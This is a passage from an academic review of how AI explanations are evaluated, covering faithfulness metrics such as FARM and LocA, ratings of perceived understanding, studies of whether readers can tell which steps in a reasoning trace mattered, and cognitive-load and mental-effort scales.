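where c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change when sentences from the explanation disappear, and c_irr(k) is the share that change when other sentences do. Suppose that, out of ten answers, eight change in the first case and two in the second. FARM is then 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. With k set to 4, the existing model's shares were 77.1% and 16.4%, for a score of 0.66. The select-and-forget model's were 86.1% and 13.9%, for a score of 0.76.

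The two shares are worth reporting separately because different models can have the same FARM. If half the answers change when the explanation is deleted and none change when other text is deleted, the score is 0.5 / 1, or 0.5. If every answer changes whatever is deleted, the score is 1 / 2, also 0.5. The first model depends on its explanations some of the time, while the second is sensitive to any missing text. Repetition in the source text can also lower FARM when the explanation is accurate. If two sentences give the area of the Kalahari and the explanation includes only one, the model can still find the figure in the other after the explanation is deleted.

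LocA is a rough measure of support, since an explanation that contains the answer has at least some connection with it. FARM is closer to a test of faithfulness, because an argument the model never used would get a FARM of 0 however well it supported the answer. FARM also requires access to the model, so the outputs available in the 2022 study were enough to compute LocA but not FARM.

### A wrong answer with a revealing explanation

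The 2020 paper criticises F1 for giving no credit to an explanation that shows exactly why the model went wrong. For example, the system gives the size of the town of Ghanzi instead of the size of the desert, and cites the sentence containing that figure.

The cited sentence is not one of the two that the annotators marked, so the explanation's F1 is 0. The wrong answer appears in the cited sentence, so LocA for this one question is 1 / (1 + 0), or 1. If deleting that sentence changes the answer and deleting any other sentence does not, FARM(1) is also 1.

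People should judge this explanation differently depending on the question. A careful annotator would choose "no" when asked whether it justifies the answer, because the size of the town is not the size of the desert. The same annotator should strongly agree that it helps them understand how the model came up with its answer, because the model has plainly mixed up the town and the desert. Here, felt understanding agrees with LocA and FARM but disagrees with how a person would judge support.

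The 2022 ratings can't show whether participants would really answer like this, because the artificial systems' wrong answers had no connection with the sentences.

### Other names for the rating

"Perceived understanding" would describe the statement better than "consistency". A researcher who uses this name treats the rating as a report of how someone feels, and readers will expect a test of whether the feeling is right, such as asking participants to predict the model's next answer. Schuff and colleagues include a similar measure, "subjective understanding", in their list of options for other researchers and describe it as "Self-reported degree of system understanding". It measures how well a person understands the whole system rather than how much an explanation helped, so an engineer who built the system might score 7 on subjective understanding and 1 on the 2022 statement.

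"Perceived transparency" is how open a system seems. A researcher who chooses it should ask whether the system appears to reveal its sources and steps, and should show that ratings rise when it reveals more. Perceived openness can rise while understanding falls. Someone given a raw reasoning trace of several thousand words may feel that nothing is hidden and still not know how the system reached its answer. The term is also easy to confuse with the technical sense of transparency, in which a model is simple enough for people to inspect.

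To measure "consistency" in its ordinary sense, researchers need a different statement, such as "The explanation fits the answer", and should check that ratings fall when the two don't match. The 2022 ratings already fell in this way, so it is hard to tell whether participants meant that they understood the model or only that the explanation fitted the answer. To find out, researchers would need explanations like the snow heat map, which show how a model decided without supporting its answer.

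## Whether a sense of understanding reflects the model's actual process

People who agree with the consistency statement may be wrong about how the model reached its answer. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues set this issue aside by assuming the explanations were faithful, but a short argument in their paper shows why ratings alone could not have settled it.

### The same explanation from a different system

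Suppose an explanation accurately describes how system A works and also convinces users that its answer is correct. Now replace A with system B, which works differently, and leave the explanation unchanged. Users find it as convincing as before, because they see the same text, but it no longer describes the process behind the answer. Schuff and colleagues use this example to show that faithfulness and plausibility can vary separately. The same reasoning applies to their consistency rating:

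1. A reader's rating depends on what is on the screen (the question, the answer and the explanation) and on what the reader already knows and believes.
2. Faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches the process that produced the answer.
3. Two systems can reach the same answer by different processes.
4. If one system replaces the other behind the same screen, the rating stays the same but the faithfulness may change.
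5. The rating alone therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful.

For the question about Ghanzi, system A might find the desert in one sentence and its area in the other. System B might ignore the question and return the largest number in the articles. If both show "900,000 km²" with the same two sentences, a reader who rates A a 6 will also rate B a 6.

The argument assumes that the reader has no other evidence. Someone who asked B about several deserts might get the area of a lake or the population of a city, and start to doubt the explanations. Ratings could also be a fair guide to faithfulness on average if unfaithful explanations usually looked worse than faithful ones. So the argument shows that a rating can't establish faithfulness, but only experiments can show how closely the two are related in practice.

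When participants in the 2022 study saw the human annotators' answers and sentences presented as a system's output, they rated them 6.1 out of 7 for showing how "the model" had reached its answer, although no model had produced them. Only two of the ten real systems scored higher.

The participants' ratings were understandable, because the researchers had told them they were looking at a system and the sentences suggested a sensible way to reach the answer. The explanations were not, strictly speaking, unfaithful, since there was no process for them to misdescribe. But if people give nearly top marks to explanations with no process behind them, high marks are poor evidence of how a real system reaches its answers.

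### Why people feel that they understand

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of individual differences in this illusion, describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they wrote their accounts. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

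Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar drop with AI explanations. In studies of 40 people and 107 crowdworkers, non-technical users saw how much each input had contributed to individual predictions and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. Participants in the 2022 study never had to explain how their system worked, so their consistency ratings are comparable to the first, higher ratings in these experiments.

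The wording of a question can add to the problem. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse this practical understanding with knowledge of the mechanism. Similarly, a reader may take "how the model came up with its answer" to mean how anyone could get from these sentences to this answer, which is a much easier question.

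Explanations can make a system seem to have abilities that it lacks. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) showed people wrong answers from systems that answered questions about pictures but could not recognise colours. People who saw explanations rated every ability higher, including colour recognition, and the median rating of overall competence rose from 1 to 2. These results contradicted the study's hypothesis that explanations would expose the weakness.

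Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of where such impressions come from. They propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would, then compare its explanation with the one they would have given themselves. As a formula,

P(label | explanation) ∝ P(label) × P(explanation | label).

The first term on the right is what a person expects before seeing the explanation. The second is larger when the explanation resembles the one the person would give for that label. Suppose someone is 73% sure that the AI gave a picture its true label, but the heat map seems three times as likely for the alternative label. The products are 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for the true label and 0.27 × 3 = 0.81 for the alternative, so their confidence that the AI chose the true label falls to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.81), or 47%.

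To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 pictures and asked which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had chosen the true label for 30 of the pictures (34%), but 41 people who saw no explanations expected it to do so 73% of the time. Heat maps, shown to another 46 people, raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it slightly when it was right. For 33 pictures, the heat maps made people's predictions worse. The theory's predictions for each picture correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86).

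The experiment measured predictions, so it doesn't directly explain consistency ratings. But if people do judge an explanation by comparing it with their own, sentences that human annotators chose should seem especially revealing, which would fit the score of 6.1.

### Testing what people understand

Researchers can check people's sense of understanding by giving them tasks that require understanding the model. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) used several such tests in one experiment. They showed 112 participants other people's details, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether each person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants made a guess, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. After each case they rated the statement "I understand the model's decision making process" from 1 to 7.

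One group saw only the prediction, a second also saw the model's confidence, and a third saw its error rates as well. The fourth saw all of this plus charts of how much each detail had counted, both in that case and on average. The fourth group reported a stronger sense of understanding the model than the second and third groups, but its ratings did not differ significantly from the first group's.

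A nine-question test at the end did show a difference between participants who had seen charts and those who had seen only predictions. Two questions tested simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. Participants saw a profile and chose the model's prediction, and the group that had seen charts did better.

As with Utility-k, people can do well on such a test just by knowing the right answers, unless it includes many of the model's mistakes or uses a task about which people have no expectations. Even with these precautions, two systems that give the same outputs on every test input, but for different reasons, are equally predictable. The replaced-system argument therefore also applies to prediction, unless the test includes inputs on which the two systems' outputs differ.

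In two other questions, participants chose which change to a person's profile would be enough to alter the prediction. The group shown charts again did better than the group shown only predictions. Researchers can choose changes that distinguish between competing explanations of how a model works. For instance, they can remove the snow from a picture of a husky and test whether people know that the label will change. But the test covers only the changes the researcher thought of, and a person may know that longer working hours would alter a prediction without knowing how the model weighs them against other factors.

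Three questions asked which details had the most or least influence. On the question about a particular profile, 64.3% of the people with charts were right, compared with nobody in the other three groups. Guessing should have produced a few right answers, so the others probably shared a mistaken idea of what mattered. This result comes from a single question, and people in the chart group had first passed a short quiz on reading such charts, which may have made them a more capable group. The test also doesn't cover how the model used each detail. Someone may know that age mattered most without knowing whether being older raised or lowered the predicted salary.

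In the last two questions, participants judged whether a given prediction was correct, and the groups did not differ. The charts therefore improved people's understanding of the model but not their ability to spot its mistakes, which is one part of actual utility.

### Explanations that are only partly correct

If people see many cases and get feedback, their ratings might start to reflect whether explanations are faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which 200 participants saw jagged curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained one stretch with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map marked the stretch the decision was based on, but participants still had to work out that its shape determined the class.

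The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. For one group, the highlighted area completely covered the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and 20 more without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

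| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions without feedback (chance: 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% explanation correctness than at 100%, but did not get meaningfully worse between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The averages don't show that, among people with fully correct explanations, some predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right.

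Participants' sense of understanding also fell, but less sharply. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. In the last group, about 18 people felt they understood, but only two could name the pattern.

Average ratings were higher where explanations were more correct, which gives the objection some support. With large groups, a researcher might detect a big difference in faithfulness by comparing average ratings. But individual ratings were a weak guide to which people had understood. Their correlations with prediction accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero in the other groups.

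Prediction was also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people with fully correct explanations who got at least 80% of the predictions right, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some may have learned to link the highlighted shape with a class without being able to describe it. Baer and colleagues therefore treat prediction and description as separate abilities.

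The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so an explanation that was right about the AI was always right about the curves. The experiment therefore can't show whether people recognise an accurate explanation of a bad decision, such as the heat map that marks snow.

### Feeling able to predict

The consistency statement doesn't mention prediction, so a weak link between the two may simply mean that they measure different things. The 2026 scale for perceived predictability is a closer match. Schuff and colleagues divide it into three parts with two statements each: whether the person has seen enough of the system, whether the system behaves regularly, and whether the person feels able to predict it overall. In the validation study with coloured shapes, scores on the three parts correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, so the researchers recommend averaging all six statements for most purposes.

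The text classifier in their second experiment sorted restaurant reviews into positive and negative. It felt more predictable to people who saw the importance of each word as a heat map than to people who saw the same values as a bar chart, but the heat-map group was no better at predicting it. That group also trusted the classifier less, so feeling able to predict a system is not the same as trusting it.

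People also found the review classifier no less predictable when random noise made it harder to predict, even though the 20 example reviews included repeated sentences so that people could notice inconsistent decisions. With the coloured shapes, people's ratings did change with predictability. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people reading a review already have their own view of whether it is positive, which gives them a false sense of knowing what the classifier will do. People have no such view about whether a red triangle belongs to class A. This explanation fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people project their own judgement onto the AI.

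The scale predicted performance in one analysis but not in another. The simple correlation between scores and correct predictions was 0.05, close to zero. In a statistical model that controlled for trust, time and other factors and allowed for curved relationships, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did predict it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. Schuff and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which participants' ratings of "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" did not predict how well they anticipated the system's outputs. That question is very close to the consistency statement, so the earlier study is the more direct warning against relying on such ratings. But with a correlation of only 0.05, the new scale can't replace testing people's predictions either.

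### Which reasoning steps mattered

A reasoning trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school-level arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest of the text before a later sentence, and had the model write that later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

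Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. For each question, they saw a trace up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. They also saw how the changed target would begin. Only one option was right, and the best performers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Technical education, familiarity with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants' expected performance was also unrelated to their actual performance. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but those answers were right only 40% of the time.

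The overall figure combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The below-chance score on Qwen's traces suggests that people were drawn to sentences that seemed important but had no effect, rather than merely guessing.

In one example from the test, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model instead starts a sentence about what it should find first. Many readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem.

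But the model can still read the 60 metres in the problem itself, so deleting the sentence that repeats it may change nothing, even if the model normally uses that sentence. And if the next sentence does change, the model might still state the length of a sprint one line later and reach the same total. The test therefore shows that readers can't tell what shaped the next sentence, but not that they are wrong about the arithmetic that led to the answer.

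*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports a similar mismatch without human participants. The researchers compared the links between steps suggested by a trace's wording with the measured influence of one step on another. To measure influence, they blocked the model's access to one step and recorded how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. For QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics, the measured influences matched the links in the text no better than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps.

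Measuring influence is also starting to take less computation. Testing every pair of sentences in a 100-sentence trace by Levy and colleagues' method would take 4,851 deletions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate each step's importance in which the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Across five datasets and four models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. Researchers could use such estimates to check readers' answers about longer traces, and about influence on the final answer instead of the next sentence.

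Some reasoning steps may have no influence on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely a model was to give each answer after every step of its reasoning. Models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning trace ended. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged, and cutting them shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance.

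A reader who sees a long check at the end of a trace could easily believe that it helped produce the answer. A check that finds no mistake may still have a purpose, since finding one might have changed the answer. But the end of the trace can mislead readers about how the model reached this particular answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

All these tests measure influence among the sentences the model wrote. If a model recalled an answer from its training data and then wrote out a calculation, no reader could pick out the recall from a list of sentences, because none of them would mention it. Levy and colleagues also had to use models whose raw traces are public. Users of commercial products often see only a summary of the trace, so even someone who could read a raw trace perfectly might not learn which steps mattered.

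### Why the feeling still matters

People's sense of understanding can affect what they do whether or not it is accurate. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for charts about an AI's decisions, and these explanations increased people's perceived understanding by about half a standard deviation. They also increased trust, and people who felt they understood more tended to trust more. The researchers note that they did not vary perceived understanding separately, so they cannot say it caused the trust. If it does, an explanation that describes the wrong process could increase trust as much as a faithful one.

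Schuff and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example from education of why it helps to measure people's sense of understanding as well as their performance. Deslauriers and colleagues compared ordinary university lectures with classes in which students worked actively on problems. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign that they were doing badly. Test scores alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but not why students might resist them.

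## Mental effort: the definition and the scales

Students in the active classes worked harder and felt that they had learned less, so effort is worth measuring separately from understanding. It is also worth measuring separately from accuracy, because two people can judge an answer equally well even if one does it at a glance and the other struggles. Schuff and colleagues took their effort question from educational psychology, where researchers use such ratings to compare ways of teaching.

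### Cognitive load theory and the Paas scale

The psychologist John Sweller proposed cognitive load theory in the 1980s. It starts from the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new elements at once. According to *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention and transfer of multimedia learning*, people get around this limit with schemas, which are structures in long-term memory that combine many elements into one. A beginner in statistics must track every step in a calculation, whereas a trained student recognises a familiar type of problem. A lesson that uses up working memory leaves little capacity for building schemas.

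Paas (1992), in *Training strategies for attaining transfer of problem-solving skill in statistics*, compared three kinds of practice. One group of students solved ordinary problems, another mostly studied worked solutions, and a third mostly completed half-finished ones. All 42 students then took a test, and after each problem they rated how much mental effort they had invested in it. Paas, Van Merriënboer and Adam (1994) report in *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research* that effort on unfamiliar test problems averaged 5.6 out of 9 after ordinary practice, 4.1 after worked solutions and 3.6 after half-finished ones. They note that test scores can miss such differences, because people can make up for a harder task by trying harder.

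Paas adapted the scale from a 1972 scale for difficulty, which ran from "very, very easy" to "very, very difficult". Each label on the new scale ends in "mental effort":

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very, very low | very low | low | rather low | neither low nor high | rather high | high | very high | very, very high |

### Load, difficulty, time and frustration

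Paas and others (2003) define mental effort as "the cognitive capacity that is actually allocated" to meeting the demands of a task, a definition cited in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (Van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues, 2012). The word "actually" separates effort from mental load, which the task and its surroundings impose. Paas and colleagues (1994) treat mental load as the same for everyone who does the task. Effort also depends on the person's knowledge, ability and motivation. The question about the desert around Ghanzi imposes the same load on every reader, but a geographer or someone who gives up may put almost no effort into it.

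Mental effort differs from difficulty. A person who gives up on a confusing explanation after one sentence could rate its difficulty at 9 and their own effort at 2. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples on learning and (meta-)cognitive load* uses separate six-statement scales for the two. The mental load scale includes "The examples were difficult to understand", and the mental effort scale includes "I have made an effort when working with the examples".

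Time spent on a task is a poor measure of mental effort. Van Gog and colleagues had secondary-school students spend exactly one minute on each of six puzzles, and the students rated their effort at 2.0 on average for easy puzzles and 5.5 for hard ones. Conversely, participants in the 2022 study spent 43 seconds per question with the DecompRC system and 118 seconds with the IRC system, but mean effort was 5.8 for both.

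Frustration is an emotion and can occur with little effort, such as when a page loads slowly. A good crossword takes effort but doesn't frustrate people who enjoy crosswords.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, has six subscales that cover several of these experiences. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used a version of it in an experiment where 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. After each task, participants answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers left out physical demand because it did not apply. The last column of the table shows what each subscale might measure when someone checks the answer about Ghanzi.

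| Subscale | Question in the 2026 experiment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | "How mentally demanding was the task?" | Connecting the town to the desert and the desert to its area |
| Physical demand | Not asked | Scrolling through ten articles |
| Temporal demand | "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" | A countdown on the screen |
| Performance | How successful the person was in giving feedback | Feeling sure of having judged correctly |
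| Effort | How hard the person had to work for their level of performance | Rereading a confusing sentence |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | Getting an explanation about the wrong desert |

The questions on mental demand and effort are closest to what the Paas scale measures. The mental demand question is about the task, while the effort question is about how hard a person worked to do as well as they did.

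Ghosh and colleagues averaged the five subscales into an overall score for cognitive load. This works only if researchers first reverse the performance answers, so that a high number means little success. Even then, the average can hide what made the task hard, so the separate answers are more informative for a study of explanations. For example, someone who answers 5 for mental demand and effort and 1 for everything else averages 2.6. Someone who was slightly rushed, slightly annoyed and unsure of their success might answer 2 for mental demand and effort and 3 for the rest, which also averages 2.6.

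Most participants in this experiment also had to answer questions meant to make them think about the AI's plan, and they rated in a separate item how mentally demanding those questions were. Researchers could likewise ask participants to rate the mental demands of a task and of an explanation separately.

### Questionnaires that split load by source

Cognitive load theory divides load into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the material and from how much the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from the way a lesson presents the material, and germane load is the work of learning itself. A questionnaire by Klepsch and others has statements for each kind, and *Punchline with(out) purpose*, a study of humour in teaching, gives examples:

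- **Intrinsic:** "This task was very complex."
- **Extraneous:** "The design of this task was unfavourable for learning."
- **Germane:** "My point while dealing with the task was to understand everything correctly."

A single effort rating cannot show which kind of load an explanation has changed. The Ghanzi question requires two facts however the system presents them, so part of the load is intrinsic. Placing those facts among 39 other sentences adds extraneous load, which a designer can remove. Germane load is less of a problem, since a reader who works hard to understand an explanation may be using it well.

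The three kinds of cognitive load are hard to separate by asking people about them. In the humour study, the two statements about germane load had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.47, which means that people did not answer them very consistently. Their scores also correlated at 0.47 with a separate statement about invested effort, and the researchers combined the two measures because they overlap in theory and in the data. Some researchers use one question for each kind of load. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load*, a study of training nurses to care for patients with delirium, measures extraneous load with "How difficult were the instructions for delirium care?" and germane load with a question about how much nurses concentrate. Concentration is close to invested effort, so this question still overlaps with measures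 of effort.

### Effort invested and effort required

Students in Paas's study rated the effort they had invested. Other researchers use his scale but ask how much effort a task required. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. During practice, most of them could ask an AI assistant for a hint or the whole answer. The researchers credit their effort question to Paas, but it reads "How much mental effort did those problems require?" A participant who got every answer from the assistant could truthfully say that the problems required a lot of effort, despite having invested almost none.

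People who had the assistant with no further intervention and people who had no assistant both gave an average practice rating of 7.6. Participants may have rated the problems and ignored how much work they had done. But people with the assistant asked for the full answer to only 18% of the problems, so they may not have invested much less effort.

However, the ratings depended on more than the problems themselves. One group earned fewer points the more help they asked the assistant for, and another received feedback on how they had used it. Both groups had the same problems, but the first group's average rating was 7.8 and the second's was 7.2, a significant difference. The gap was about as large on the final test, when nobody had any help. People probably judge how much effort a task requires partly by how much they put in, so the two wordings overlap but are not equivalent.

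The difference between invested and required effort matters most when people can avoid the work, as they can by skipping an AI explanation and accepting the answer. Low invested effort may then mean that the explanation was clear or that people did not read it. Asking about required effort does not solve this, because someone who skipped the explanation has to guess how much effort it required.

In a third wording, described by Van Gog and colleagues, people rate how hard they were trying on a scale from 0 to 10. This is less about the task and more about motivation, since a conscientious participant might give a high rating even for an easy question.

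### Reading an explanation and judging an answer

The 2022 question was about the effort "to decide if the system's answer is correct". However, in their list of measures for other researchers, Schuff and colleagues describe mental demand as that of "processing the explanation". These two kinds of effort can differ widely. Suppose a system answers the Ghanzi question with all 41 sentences from the articles but puts the two useful ones at the top. One reader reads all 41 before deciding, while another stops after the first two.

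| Question | Reader who finishes all 41 sentences | Reader who stops after two |
|---|---|---|
| How much effort did you invest in reading the explanation? | High | Low |
| How much effort does it take to read the whole explanation? | High | High, but this is a guess |
| How much effort did you invest in deciding whether the answer is correct? | High if reading counts, otherwise low | Low |
| How much effort did it require to decide whether the answer is correct? | Low, since two sentences were enough, or high if the reader counts all the reading | Low |

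The last row is closest to the 2022 wording. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation makes checking easier, because a long explanation shouldn't get a bad score if its first lines are enough to decide. But participants have to judge whether reading counts as part of deciding. That may be one reason the explanations with all the facts got almost the same effort rating as the short ones in 2022, even though the useful sentences were not at the top.

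The opposite case is a short explanation that doesn't help the reader judge the answer. If the system answers "900,000 km²" and shows one sentence about a football club, the explanation takes little effort to read, but deciding whether the answer is correct is hard. Researchers who ask only about the effort of reading would give this explanation an excellent score.

Home-made items often reveal little about the effort of checking an answer, which may involve comparing the explanation with a source or redoing a calculation. The ease-of-understanding ratings in *Explanation Navigator* and in Lim and colleagues' study are examples. To measure the effort of both reading and checking, researchers could ask "How much mental effort did you invest in reading the explanation?" and then "How much mental effort did you invest in deciding whether the answer was correct, apart from reading the explanation?"

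### Rating after each task or once at the end

Van Gog and colleagues ran four experiments on when to ask. Their students solved puzzles about days of the week in their heads. An easy one was "Suppose yesterday was Tuesday. What day of the week is tomorrow?" A hard one asked for the same thing but gave a different clue: Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday. (The answers are Thursday and Wednesday.)

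In the first experiment, 87 students solved three easy and three hard puzzles. Those who rated their effort after each puzzle gave an average rating of 3.75. Those who gave a single rating at the end averaged 5.23, close to the first group's average of 5.47 for the hard puzzles alone. The order of the puzzles made no difference, so students were not simply rating the last puzzle.

In the second experiment, 39 students rated their effort on each of six puzzles and, right afterwards, their effort overall. The six ratings averaged 3.99, but the overall rating was still higher, at 4.87.

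The third experiment suggests that the single rating is higher only partly because hard tasks count for more when people look back. When all six puzzles were easy, the two methods gave about the same result (1.25 and 1.14). When all six were hard, the single rating was still higher (6.00 compared with 5.46), although there were no easy puzzles for the hard ones to outweigh.

Memory seems to affect the ratings. In the fourth experiment, 107 students gave all their ratings at the end, and only half knew in advance that they would. Among students who gave a single rating, the average was 4.68 for those who knew and 5.59 for those who did not. Other students rated each puzzle from memory. Those who knew gave the easy puzzles 2.28 and those who did not gave them 3.67, apparently because they had lost track of which puzzles were easy. Both groups gave the hard puzzles 5.9.

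Van Gog and colleagues also suggest that people may rate a series of tasks as one long task, or that unpleasant experiences weigh more heavily than pleasant ones. They recommend asking for a rating after each task.

In the 2022 study, a single effort rating covered 25 answers. This may make comparisons between systems unfair, because a single rating could raise scores more for systems whose answers vary more in effort. Suppose every answer from system A rates 4.5 for effort, while half of system B's answers rate 2 and half rate 5.5. B has the lower average, 3.75. But if people rated B as the students rated their mixed puzzles, its single rating would be about 5.2, and A could seem easier.

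Asking participants to rate their mental effort after every answer lengthens the session and also makes them pay attention to their effort, which they might not otherwise do. Researchers who ask only once should at least tell every participant in advance that the question is coming, since the warning alone changed the students' ratings by almost a point.

### Evidence on single-item scales

In the same 1994 paper, Paas and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for the effort ratings in the statistics study and 0.82 in a later study of geometry problems. The 0.90 measures how consistently students rated 28 different problems in one study. A page on the scale by the Learning Lab at the University of Duisburg-Essen wrongly lists it as retest reliability, which measures how similar people's ratings are on two occasions.

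This makes a big difference to anyone who asks only once. Alpha rises with the number of ratings. With the standardised formula, an alpha of 0.90 for 28 ratings implies an average correlation of only about 0.24 between the ratings of any two problems:

r = 0.90 / (28 − 0.90 × 27) = 0.24.

For the six geometry problems with an alpha of 0.82, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.43 for a single rating. An average of many ratings can therefore reliably measure how much effort a person invested even when each rating is a weak measure. Researchers who collect one rating per person cannot cite 0.90 as the reliability of that rating.

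The scale is sensitive to differences between tasks. In the statistics study, mean effort rose from 2.4 for practice problems to 4.4 for unfamiliar test problems. Van Gog and colleagues also cite a review of research by Yeo and Neal, who found that single questions work as well as longer questionnaires when the construct is unambiguous, and who consider perceived effort such a construct. Perceived effort may be unambiguous for a student who has just solved a puzzle. This is less clear when a screen contains a question, an answer and an explanation, because the person could be rating the effort of dealing with any of them.

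Validity is harder to establish than reliability. Paas and colleagues note that their two studies could not test it, and their conclusions assume that people can report their own effort accurately. Harder problems should get higher ratings whether a scale measures effort or difficulty, so that pattern can't show which one it measures. *Designing Reciprocative Dynamic Linking to improve learners’ Representational Competence in interactive learning environments* summarises better evidence from an experiment by DeLeeuw and Mayer. Effort ratings were most sensitive to how complex the topic was, while difficulty ratings were most sensitive to how well learners later applied what they had learned. People therefore seem to distinguish between the two questions, although this doesn't prove that effort ratings measure effort.

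### Measures that do not rely on self-report

Response time is the easiest alternative to collect, and it measures how long a person had the task on the screen. A short time may mean that the explanation was clear, that the person guessed, or that they trusted the system and moved on. Recording clicks and scrolling can help distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show whether a person looking at a paragraph is thinking about it.

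Physiological measures can detect effort that people don't notice or would rather not admit. In the geometry study, researchers recorded students' heartbeats and analysed how the time between beats varied. One component of this variation, linked to blood pressure, usually shrinks when people concentrate. It fell from 3,408 units at rest to 2,358 during practice and 2,292 during the test. The measure therefore distinguished work from rest but not practice from the harder test, although students' own effort ratings rose from 3.8 to 5.7 between the two. It was also unreliable, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.45 between four periods of rest. The method needs at least 100 seconds of recording, so it would not suit a study in which people judge most answers faster than that.

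Pupils widen within seconds when people think hard, so an eye tracker could show which part of an explanation took the most effort. But pupils react even more strongly to light. A heat map with dark colours and a page of plain text differ in brightness, so researchers would have to match the brightness of the displays before comparing them. Wider pupils can also reflect surprise or excitement, for example when a reader discovers that the answer is wrong.

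Researchers can measure mental effort by giving participants a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone, while they judge answers. The more mental capacity the main task takes up, the more slowly participants should react to the tone. Researchers could play tones both while people read the explanation and while they decide about the answer, to measure the effort of each separately without relying on anyone's interpretation of "effort". However, the tones add work and may change how carefully people read. Some participants may concentrate on the tones and neglect the explanation, so researchers need to check that accuracy on the main task has not fallen.

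## What effort ratings show about explanations

Even when people report their effort accurately, a low rating doesn't show that an explanation helped. Suppose three people see the answer "900,000 km²" with the two sentences about Ghanzi and the Kalahari, and each rates the effort of judging it at 2 out of 9. One reads both sentences and finds everything needed to check the answer. Another sees a tidy explanation and clicks "correct" without reading it. The third is a geographer who already knew the answer. The explanation made checking easier only for the first person.

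Researchers can tell these cases apart if they also record decisions, time and clicks, and ask a group that sees no explanations to rate the effort of the same task.

| Why the rating is low | Wrong answers accepted | Time and clicks | Effort rated without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation made checking easy | Fewer than without it, or equally few | Enough time to read it | Higher |
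| The person did not check | As many as without it, or more | Too little time to read it | High or low |
| The task was easy anyway | Few, with or without it | Short, with or without it | Equally low |

Wrong answers are the most informative, because someone who accepts a right answer does the same thing whether or not they checked it.

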